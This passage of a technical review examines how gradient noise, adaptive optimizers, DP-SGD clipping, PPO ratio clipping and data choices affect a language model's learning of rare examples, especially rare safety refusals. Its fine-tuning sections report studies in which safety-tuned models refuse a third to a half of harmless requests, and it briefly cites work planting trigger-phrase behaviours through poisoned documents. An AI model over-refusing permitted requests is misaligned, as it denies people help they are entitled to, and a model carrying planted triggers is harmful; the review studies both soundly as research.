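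The results also leave open the possibility that noise delays learning from rare examples. The noisy runs were behind until the switch, and Vyas and colleagues didn't measure whether they were further behind on rare data. If training ended before a model caught up, the model would have underlearned the refusal, even though nothing had permanently prevented it from learning it.

Results from a single pass over the training data may not carry over to fine-tuning on a small safety dataset, which often involves several passes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best batch size for two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 sequences when the training recipe included more regularization. According to the paper, this is probably because small-batch noise had been providing some of the same regularizing effect.

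If noise discourages overfitting in this way, it might help the model learn rare classes. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on versions of CIFAR-100. Batch size made little difference when the classes were balanced, but smaller batches gave better accuracy under strong imbalance, even though many of them contained no minority examples. They suggest that the noise limits overfitting to the majority. Smaller batches also mean more training steps per pass through the data, so a weak signal could explain the result just as well.

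### Recent studies that score rare groups

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary batch size and report rare groups separately, and most of those change something else along with the noise. The most relevant language-model experiment is still that of Srećković and colleagues, in which smaller batches removed SGD's extra disadvantage on rare tokens. They ran some experiments with a fixed number of tokens and others with a fixed number of steps, but broke down the results by token frequency only for the fixed-token runs. In those runs, smaller batches also meant more steps, so the rare-token result doesn't show how much noise alone impairs learning.

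*Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why SGD treats tokens fairly evenly in small batches. Below a certain batch size, noise limits the learning rate about equally for every token, common or rare, so a single rate works for all of them.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) injected invented facts into the continued pretraining of Pythia 160M and repeated the experiment with batches of 1,024 sequences instead of 32. The model still memorized the facts more readily than it generalized from them. But the number of injected sequences per batch stayed the same, so their share of the batch fell 32-fold. The larger-batch run therefore tested dilution more than noise, much like the work of Souly and colleagues on planted documents.

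Clarke and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German only when trained with larger batches. This is still the best evidence of harm from gradient noise in a language model. They used AdamW, and recent theory suggests that the choice of optimizer matters a great deal.

### Noise and optimizers that rescale their steps

Adam, Muon and sign descent all normalize their updates in some way, so they could have the same problem that Francazi and colleagues found with per-class normalization.

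*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam-type optimizers can converge to too low a probability for a rare token, as well as converging slowly. The loss pushes the token's probability down slightly in each batch where the token is absent and up hard when it appears. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each push by the recent size of the gradients, which is largest just after the token has appeared, so it shrinks the upward push a lot and the later downward pushes less and less.

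For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals, the predicted probability settles at a fraction

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

of the true frequency when the gaps are long. Here $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages squared gradients. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the pushes in both directions equally. Larger batches do help, and so does a longer average.

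Kar tested this in a model that learns only the frequencies of 5,000 tokens. When tokens arrived at random and $\kappa$ was near 5, RMSProp gave them about 3% of their true probability, below the 22% that the formula predicts. When $\kappa$ was between about 0.2 and 1, RMSProp's bias was slightly upward. SGD was off by only about 4% on average for tokens with $\kappa$ of at least 1. Both optimizers used the same data and loss, so noise did suppress rare data here, though only with certain optimizers and in a very simple model.

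The screen-reader preference has the same structure, since every ordinary comparison pushes against it. With batches of 256, one comparison that favors it appears about every 40 steps. If the optimizer averages over 20 steps, a common setting, $\kappa$ is about 2 and the formula gives 58% of the true frequency. If it averages over 1,000 steps, the formula gives 99%. The absolute difference is tiny because the true frequency is only one in 10,000. The painkiller refusal is less exposed if the network has separate parameters for the hint of self-harm, because ordinary messages then don't push those parameters down between refusals.

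Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, studied Muon in a simple memory with one common and one rare association. With the exact average gradient, Muon learns both at the same speed. With random batches and no momentum, it does so only if the batch size exceeds

$$B_{\text{bal}} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of the rare association. Below that size, more than half of all batches contain only the common one, and its lead keeps growing. For a share of one in 10,000 the threshold is about 6,900 examples. With batches of 256, the common association's lead over its alternatives grows about 39 times as fast as the rare one's. That is a large imbalance, though at the start of training plain SGD's would be 9,999 to 1.

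Momentum reduces the problem by averaging gradients over past batches. At a typical setting of 0.95, it makes the mix of examples in batches of 256 about as steady as in batches of 10,000. But it doesn't make rare examples appear more often, so Chen, Li and colleagues don't treat momentum and larger batches as equivalent.

They also show that if noise is equally strong in every direction and much larger than the signal, Muon's average step is proportional to the gradient, so its advantage on rare facts disappears.

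In one of their simulations, sign descent even made the model steadily worse at the rare association while improving it on the common one. The rare association made up 5% of the data, each batch held a single example, and the two associations shared coordinates in such a way that every step on the common one pushed the rare one backwards. Noise also hurt sign descent in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025), which studied a simple model with a few common classes and many rare ones. Sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, but a lower one at 32,768.

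Boosting a rare signal involves a tradeoff between speed and noise even without these optimizers. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) analyses a linear model with one feature that appears in half the examples and another that appears in one in 10,000. Rescaling the rare feature makes the model learn it faster but makes the estimate of its effect noisier. Lowering the learning rate reduces this noise but slows learning again. Whether the boost is worthwhile depends on how large the rare feature's effect is relative to the noise.

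The most direct test would be to train a language model at several noise levels, keeping the number of steps and the average gradient the same, and then score a rare refusal separately. Nobody appears to have done this. Plain SGD would best isolate the effect of noise, but developers would learn more from a run with AdamW or Muon.

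## How clipping and added noise affect rare examples

The clearest evidence of harm to learning from rare examples comes from private training, in which developers shrink ("clip") large gradients and add random noise to every update. This limits what an outsider can learn from the model about any one person's data. Developers train most language models without this protection, but they usually still clip gradients in milder ways. How much the harm affects ordinary training therefore depends on whether clipping or noise causes it, and on the kind of clipping.

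### How DP-SGD works

Differential privacy guarantees that if two training sets differ in a single example, the probability of any outcome under one is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus a tiny constant. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

The usual way to get this guarantee for a neural network is differentially private SGD (DP-SGD). Each step of the algorithm does the following:

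1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$, without changing its direction.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters against the result.

In symbols, with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$:

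$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i} g_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right]$$

The second step, per-example clipping, prevents any one example from changing the summed gradient by more than $C$. Noise of a similar size then hides whether the example was included.

The differential privacy guarantee itself limits what a model can learn from one example. Suppose that without a certain refusal in the training set, one training run in 10,000 would produce a model that refuses a particular message. At $\varepsilon = 8$, adding that refusal can raise the proportion to 30% at most. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 0.03%. Each additional refusal multiplies the limit by another $e^{\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ two refusals are enough to remove it in this case. Any further harm to rare groups comes from the way DP-SGD achieves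 the guarantee.

### Why clipping affects unusual examples most

With a clipping threshold of 1, a gradient of length 20 from an example that the network gets badly wrong shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 from an example that it handles well stays the same. The ratio between their lengths drops from 40:1 to 2:1.

Clipping also changes the direction of the update. For example, a batch might contain one painkiller refusal whose gradient has length 20 and points north, and 255 ordinary messages whose gradients each have length 0.5 and point east. The total points about 9 degrees north of east before clipping and less than half a degree north of east afterwards. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) compared updates that had only the clipped length with updates that had only the clipped direction, without added noise, and found that the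 change in direction did more harm.

*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) explains that common classes still contribute in proportion to their size after clipping, because clipping happens before the gradients are added up and examples of the same class have similar gradients. The weak-signal problem therefore remains, and clipping makes it worse.

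Clipping depends on the length of a gradient, not on whether the example is rare. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which private training disproportionately harmed an overrepresented group because its gradients were longer on average.

### The rare digit

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first showed the unequal effect. Its most informative experiment cut the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. Training used batches of 256, a clipping threshold of 1 and noise of 0.8. The experiment compared the 8s with the 2s, a common class that the network seldom confused with 8s.

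| Training | Accuracy on 8s (rare) | Accuracy on 2s (common) |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or added noise | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | not given |
| Added noise only | 93% | not given |
| Both (DP-SGD) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping or noise alone lowers accuracy on the rare digit by four points, but together they lower it by 20. The painkiller refusal illustrates part of the reason. If it makes up one in 10,000 examples and its gradient has length 20, it adds an average of 0.51 to the total for a batch of 256. Noise of 0.8 is about 1.6 times that. Clipping cuts the refusal's average contribution to 0.026 but doesn't reduce the noise, which is now 31 times the signal. Random sampling alone gave a ratio of 6.25 in the earlier calculation, so the added noise is five times as strong as the sampling noise. The accumulated signal now takes about 1,000 steps to match the accumulated noise, instead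 of 39.

This can't fully explain the result for the rare digit. A batch contained two or three 8s on average, so even their clipped signal was larger than the noise in any one direction. But DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and the network had 431,000 of them. The noise vector in each step had a length of about 525, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients can't be longer than 256. The noise kept pushing the network away from good solutions, and the clipped gradients were too short to bring it back. With clipping alone, the rare digit's average gradient fell from 116 to below 20 over 50 passes through the data. With clipping and noise, it rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes.

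*Inference and Interference* (2023) supports this explanation. Training with noise alone reached the same final test accuracy as ordinary SGD, while clipping slowed progress and stopped DP-SGD from recovering from the noise.

These results offer little support for the claim that gradient noise suppresses learning from rare examples. The noise that DP-SGD adds is equally strong everywhere in parameter space, so it can't produce the drift that Wentworth derived.

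Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits but somewhat reduced privacy. Longer training didn't narrow the gap. With only 50 images of the rare digit, the network couldn't learn it at any $\varepsilon$ below 10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare types of animals. They also trained a small language model on Reddit posts. The private version used a narrower vocabulary than the ordinary one, and it predicted less accurately for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, though not for those with larger ones. They attribute this to clipping and noise together, because posts made up of common words produced small, similar updates that weren't clipped and still had an effect despite the noise.

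### Can tuning remove the gap?

A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues argued that the gap is mostly an artefact of researchers reusing settings, such as the learning rate, that suited ordinary training. When they tuned the settings for private training, the gap often disappeared. Demelius and colleagues checked this on four tabular and two image datasets, and found that the size of the gap varied between datasets and measures. On the Adult income dataset, for example, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the model ranked people by income. Tuning often gave a better compromise between accuracy and fairness, but it didn't reliably remove the gap.

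They similarly concluded that the benefits of DPSGD-Global-Adapt may depend too much on the choice of settings. This variant scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve the direction of the update. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposed adjusting the clipping threshold for each group instead, but that requires developers to know which group each example belongs to.

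### A theory of lost memorization

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, work out how DP-SGD interferes with memorization, which networks need for accuracy on unusual data. In their model, every image has two parts: a signal that it shares with the rest of its class, and a pattern $\xi$ of its own. The network memorizes an image by aligning its weights with that pattern. After $T$ steps, the alignment is at least of the order of

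$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta\Lambda}{n\sqrt{m}}\,(1-q_t)\,\|\xi\|^2 \;-\; \text{a term proportional to the added noise}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $m$ the number of neurons per class and $q_t$ the probability that the network gives the correct label at step $t$. The factor $\Lambda$ is below 1 and gets smaller as the clipping threshold falls. So clipping shrinks every update that contributes to memorization, and the added noise undoes some of the memorization that remains.

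In a second theorem, on test error, the noise term that hinders memorized patterns grows with the square root of the data's dimension (about 32 for the paper's 1,000-dimensional synthetic data), while the matching term for the shared signal does not. DP-SGD should therefore reduce accuracy more on images that a network can classify only by memorizing similar ones.

Their experiments used a clipping threshold of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 8. On the synthetic data, ordinary training learned the shared signal and memorized the individual patterns to about the same extent. DP-SGD reduced memorization far more than it reduced learning of the shared signal. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ranked test images by how much each added to the variety within its class. Ordinary training was almost equally accurate on all of them, but DP-SGD was clearly less accurate on the most unusual ones.

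The theorem compares upper limits on the error, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher error. The experiments always applied clipping and noise together, so only the theory separates their effects. The results don't concern sampling noise, because the theory assumes that each batch contains a fixed fraction of the dataset.

"Long-tailed" here means atypical within a class, and the synthetic classes were all the same size. When the shared signal was strong, private training came close to the best possible accuracy. DP-SGD might therefore do less harm to the painkiller refusal, which resembles other refusals, than to an isolated example. Harm to isolated examples is hard to avoid because, as Li and colleagues point out, privacy methods that stop a model from memorizing mislabelled data also discard valid atypical examples.

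### Clipping the whole batch

Language-model developers normally use global-norm clipping, which averages the gradients first and then shrinks the average if it is too long. This shrinks the gradients of rare examples much less than per-example clipping does, at least when batches are large. If the other gradients in a batch of 256 are small, a gradient of length 20 adds about 0.08 to the average, far below a threshold of 1. In a batch of 8 it adds 2.5, and clipping reduces that to 40% of its length.

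Clipping shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction, so the refusal keeps its influence relative to the other seven examples in its batch. Over many batches, its relative influence falls because clipping shrinks only the gradients of batches that contain it. If every batch's gradient exceeds the threshold by a similar amount, clipping shrinks them all about equally and the refusal's relative influence hardly changes.

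At a batch size of 1, global-norm and per-example clipping are the same. Souly and colleagues planted behaviours in GPT-3.5 Turbo at that batch size, but it isn't known whether OpenAI's service clips gradients.

Adam can partly offset the effect of clipping. If the refusal is the only example that affects a parameter, and clipping cuts each of its gradients to 40%, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update both shrink to 40% and the step stays the same. This doesn't work if ordinary messages also affect the parameter, or in private training, where clipping doesn't shrink the added noise.

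### A bias that more training can't remove

When no single parameter value minimises every example's loss, clipping can change the solution that training reaches. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich prove this in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023), using a shared-parameter problem like the one Bachoc and colleagues analysed. In this problem, each example's gradient equals the parameter's distance from the value that minimises that example's loss.

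If one example in 10,000 wants the parameter to be 20 and the rest want 0, then with a threshold of 1 and a small learning rate, the parameter settles at these values:

| Clipping | Final value of the parameter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| Global-norm, batches of 256 | 0.0020 |
| Global-norm, batches of 8 | 0.0008 |
| Per-example | 0.0001 |

Per-example clipping would remove 95% of the already small influence of a screen-reader preference that has no cue. When a refusal has its own parameters, clipping only slows the learning of it, and only until its gradient norm falls below the clipping threshold.

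More generally, Koloskova and colleagues show that clipped SGD may be unable to get the average gradient below a level of about

$$\min\left(\sigma_g,\ \frac{\sigma_g^2}{c}\right)$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise and $c$ is the threshold. Reducing the learning rate doesn't remove this floor. With full-batch training there is no floor for global-norm clipping, which then affects only the speed. So sampling noise can permanently suppress a rare preference here, but only in combination with clipping.

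*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) gives conditions under which the bias disappears. The model must be able to fit every example, and the batch size must be at least $72(\rho-1)$. Here $\rho$ is the average squared length of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient, at the parameter setting where this ratio is largest. If the painkiller refusals are the only examples left to fit, $\rho$ is at least 10,000, so the guarantee requires batches of at least about 720,000 examples.

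That is far more than this case needs, since nothing opposes the refusals. The first condition is harder for language models to meet, because they can't predict every next word. Lobanov and Koloskova find that even without it, the remaining error shrinks as the batch size $B$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$ when the threshold is high enough. This is somewhat reassuring for pretraining with very large batches, but less so for fine-tuning with small ones.

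Kar expects a similar difference for Adam's bias against rare tokens, which comes from sampling alone. The bias could affect many tokens in small-batch fine-tuning, but only extremely rare ones when batches contain millions of tokens.

### Ratio clipping in reinforcement learning

A different kind of clipping limits how fast a language model's behavior can change during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a score. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more probable and those in worse-than-average answers less probable. Developers often take several update steps on the same answers to save time, so the model increasingly differs from the version that wrote them.

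PPO, a widely used algorithm, limits this movement with ratio clipping. Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be how much better than average the answer was. With the usual range of 0.2, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

For a token in a good answer, the gradient becomes zero once $r$ exceeds 1.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets no further upward push from the gradient once its probability passes 0.012. The upper limit never affects a token that starts at 0.9, because its probability would have to exceed 1.08, and probabilities can't be greater than 1.

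The limit resets whenever the model generates new answers. If no update overshoots the limit, a token's probability needs at least 22 rounds of new answers to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

Ratio clipping affects tokens that are rare in the model's own output, which has little to do with how rare they are in the training data. For example, "wait" is common in ordinary text, but a model may rarely use it in the middle of a calculation. The clipping also doesn't depend on how often a prompt appears. If a model already refuses the one-in-10,000 painkiller message with high probability, clipping hardly affects it. If the model begins a refusal only 1% of the time, clipping slows any increase in that probability. But the model must first sample a refusal for training to reinforce, and 16 sampled answers have only a 15% chance of including one.

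*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drew attention to the problem. During training on mathematics, the model's answers quickly became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that clipping was holding back unusual continuations. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 made the answers more varied. This change, one of several made in sequence, raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%. The researchers did not loosen the lower limit, because that would have let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

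*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a 456-billion-parameter model, found that some of the affected tokens were words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. These tokens tended to pass the limit in the first update and contributed nothing to later ones. Raising the limit helped less in MiniMax's setup, which took 16 rounds of updates on each set of answers. MiniMax instead developed CISPO, which caps the weight $r$ but never sets a token's gradient to zero. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many steps. MiniMax still used a version of CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

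Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that both remedies treat a symptom of PPO's reliance on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although the change is only about 0.1 percentage points. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 points, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81. The ratio is also unreliable for improbable tokens because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can give them noticeably different probabilities, even with identical parameters. Their alternative, DPPO, limits the estimated change in the probabilities themselves. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model more stably than standard ratio clipping and reached a higher score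 on AIME 2024.

Other results suggest that improbable tokens have too much influence. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so the gradient for a token at 0.01 is about ten times as large as for one at 0.9. In the paper's experiments, updating only the least probable tokens changed the probabilities of the most probable tokens more than updating the most probable tokens directly did. In good answers, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 moved in the right direction. Reducing the influence of improbable tokens improved results on logic puzzles by up to 46%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also found that tokens with a probability below 0.2 account for most of the update.

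The two sets of findings are compatible because a token's gradient is largest when the token is improbable, and ratio clipping takes effect only after the token's probability has changed. With 16 updates on the same answers, an improbable token can dominate the first update, exceed the clipping limit, and contribute no gradient to the other 15.

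## Refusals and other rare safety examples in fine-tuning

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with safe answers. These datasets can be small, and a case as unusual as the painkiller refusal might appear in them only a few times. Models learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests from very few examples, although both the noise account and the weak-signal account would suggest that this is difficult. They are much worse at learning when they shouldn't refuse.

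### Ten examples or a thousand

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues showed that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction data made models substantially safer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that the same study also found that over-refusal increased with more than about 2,000 safety examples. The models turned down more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

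Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, and then on only 10 examples from each. The table shows how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, averaged over three tests, and how often it answered the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in a test called XSTest.

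| Safety dataset | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples produced most of the improvement in safety, and with STAR-1 nearly all of it. The model descends from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which responded safely to 83% of the same harmful requests, so it wasn't learning to refuse from scratch. The ten examples probably restored safe behavior that reasoning training had weakened. Xie and colleagues likewise conclude that this kind of safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

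The last column is less encouraging because the model refused about half of the harmless requests or more after training on ten examples. More data didn't reliably help. Adding 990 examples from DirectRefusal, which repeats much the same short refusal, made almost no difference to over-refusal. The full R1-ACT dataset did much better, but it differed from the small sample in more than size. The ten sampled examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset also teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful before responding.

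Ten refusals can't show a model whether to refuse only harmful requests or anything that sounds alarming. Clarke and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their experiments with the user called Michael, and ordinary examples resolved it.

These results are weak evidence about gradient noise because the fine-tuning set, though tiny, contained only safety examples, so they appeared in every batch. Souly and colleagues came closer to testing examples that make up a small share of the training data, but their trigger phrase was much easier to recognize than a hint of self-harm.

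Having many examples doesn't guarantee learning, either. When Xie and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, fine-tuning on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples did not change the model's safety scores at all. After the model rephrased the same examples in its own words, fine-tuning on them raised the average score from 38.3% to 98.7%. It is suspicious that the first set of scores exactly matched those from before fine-tuning, and the low learning rate may have contributed. If the result holds up, the wording of examples can matter more than a hundredfold difference in their number.

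### Learning when not to refuse

Li and colleagues built LIS, a dataset of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests. The other half are harmless requests that one AI model rewrote until a safety filter wrongly flagged them, while another model checked that they were still harmless. The answers to these requests help with the harmless part and avoid anything risky.

The model used for training was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no earlier safety training. TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the harmful half of LIS, contains only safety data, while WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that look harmful.

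| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| LIS, harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| LIS, harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
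| LIS, both | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |

An eightfold increase in TRIDENT-Edge examples barely changed either error rate, while a hundredfold increase in WildJailbreak examples reduced both by seven or eight points. This would make sense if a model needs few examples to start refusing but many varied ones to learn which requests not to refuse. Results from a second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, also fit this explanation. With the full WildJailbreak dataset, that model refused 28% of harmless requests instead of 33%, and its rate of unsafe answers stayed at about 10%.

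Even the LIS model had not learned the boundary well. It refused only 11% of the harmless requests in FalseReject, whose method had inspired the rewriting procedure, but 52% of those in another test, EvoRefuse.

A simple calculation shows why the variety of refusal examples matters. Suppose people hint at self-harm in 100 equally common ways, and a network has to learn each one separately. On average, 10 refusals drawn at random would cover about 10 of these ways, 100 would cover about 63, and 300 about 95. A developer who chose one example for each way could cover all of them with 100.

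Li and colleagues chose their harmful requests on a similar principle. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into often interpretable features, such as financial fraud. They kept the features that were active more often on safety prompts than on ordinary ones, then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word. Each feature counted once, however rare. By one measure, 1,200 requests chosen this way covered 92% of safety features, compared with 71% for a random sample.

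The benefit was largest for disguised harmful requests, such as those that hide their purpose with role-play. In a comparison of 1,200-example samples from another dataset, the chosen examples cut unsafe answers to disguised requests from 24% to 17% on one test and from 20% to 10% on another. For plainly harmful requests in the same two tests, the rates fell from 8.0% to 6.4% and from 3.5% to 2.2%.

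### The wording of the refusal

A model can also learn more about the boundary from the same requests if the answers are better. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models without earlier safety training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They changed only the answers to the harmful requests, which usually combine a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two tests of each kind:

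| Form of the safe answer | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

With the standard form of answer, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. With reasons alone, it answered that question but still refused to explain how to blow up a house. This improvement came with a small loss of safety, which was clearer in Mistral 7B. When trained on reasons that named the requested action, that model fulfilled 6% and 8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% and 0% for the standard form.

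Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues, such as the words "blow up". Under the weak-signal account, one possible reason is that the 256 examples contain much the same apology, so their gradients reinforce one another, while the details that distinguish one harmful request from another appear in only a few examples. The experiment concerns learning new behaviour, but it didn't test this explanation, because a fifth of the examples were safety examples and the noise level never varied.

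Most of these tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous, or harmful ones in disguise. The painkiller message is different because it asks an ordinary question with a hint of self-harm. A model could catch that hint by refusing anything remotely worrying, but it would then wrongly refuse too many other messages. If one message in 10,000 calls for a refusal and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the others, it makes about 100 wrong refusals for every right one.

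### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

When developers fine-tune a model on a narrower task, such as classification, they often mix in a small share of safety examples so that it doesn't forget how to refuse harmful requests. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of examples can make a large difference. They added safety examples equal to 1% of the training data while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven tasks. The model gave harmful answers to an average of 59.23% of harmful requests with randomly chosen examples, and 13.70% with examples chosen by their method.

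The method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. Zhang and colleagues first average the network's internal states over a set of safe refusals, and then over a set of harmful answers. For any request and answer $d$, they calculate how much closer its internal state is to the refusals, averaged over the network's $L$ layers:

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l(d),C_r^l)-\cos(h^l(d),C_c^l)\right]$$

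Here $h^l(d)$ is the state at layer $l$, and $C_r^l$ and $C_c^l$ are its averages for refusals and harmful answers. The method computes $R$ twice for each request, once with the dataset's safe answer and once with the model's own answer. The examples with the largest gap go into the training set.

A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea. They divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and gave both groups the same one-sentence refusal as the target. In all three models tested, training on the requests the model had answered led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had refused.

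If the model already refuses a request, that example's gradient is small, so even many such examples add little to the average gradient. Choosing requests that the model gets wrong makes each example contribute more without increasing the share of safety examples in the training data.

The result concerns forgetting and doesn't isolate the effect of noise. It does show that a 1% share can be enough to preserve refusals fairly well, though that is still 100 times the share of the painkiller refusal. The method also can't choose a painkiller refusal unless somebody has written one for the candidate pool.

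### How harmless training erodes refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of this damage comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. With the default settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of 520 harmful requests. They cut this to 4.62%, without reducing performance on general instructions, by adjusting the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before each update).

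Smaller learning rates and larger batches both helped, as one would expect if gradient noise were moving the model out of a safe region. But these changes can also reduce how far the average gradient moves the parameters. Kim and colleagues added extra passes to compensate for slower learning, but they didn't hold that distance fixed. They also found that models whose parameters had moved further from their starting point tended to be less safe. Less movement could therefore explain the improvement, whether the movement came from noise or from the average gradient.

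In one of their experiments, which does test random movement, they added Gaussian noise directly to the parameters. They found that refusals disappeared when the noise's standard deviation reached 0.004, while general performance declined more slowly. Refusals are therefore more fragile than other abilities, at least under random changes to the parameters.

Gradient noise would probably take a long time to cause a disturbance that large. With AdamW at the default learning rate of 0.00002, each parameter moves by roughly that amount or less per step. If every step were pure noise, a parameter would typically move about $0.00002\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, and would take about 40,000 steps to move 0.004. A pass through Dolly takes at most about 1,800 steps. At ten times the learning rate, 400 steps would be enough. Real gradient noise isn't spread evenly over the parameters, so it could do damage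 sooner if it were strongest in the directions that matter for refusals.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made safety degrade much more in most of their experiments. This result can't distinguish between the two explanations either, for the same reason.

Better settings helped less with difficult requests. For Llama 2, they only reduced the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model also answered only 75% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 80%, so some of the apparent gain in safety may have come from a greater tendency to refuse. Keeping a running average of the parameters during training lowered the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests to 37.3%, with no significant increase in over-refusal.

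### Harmless examples with large gradients

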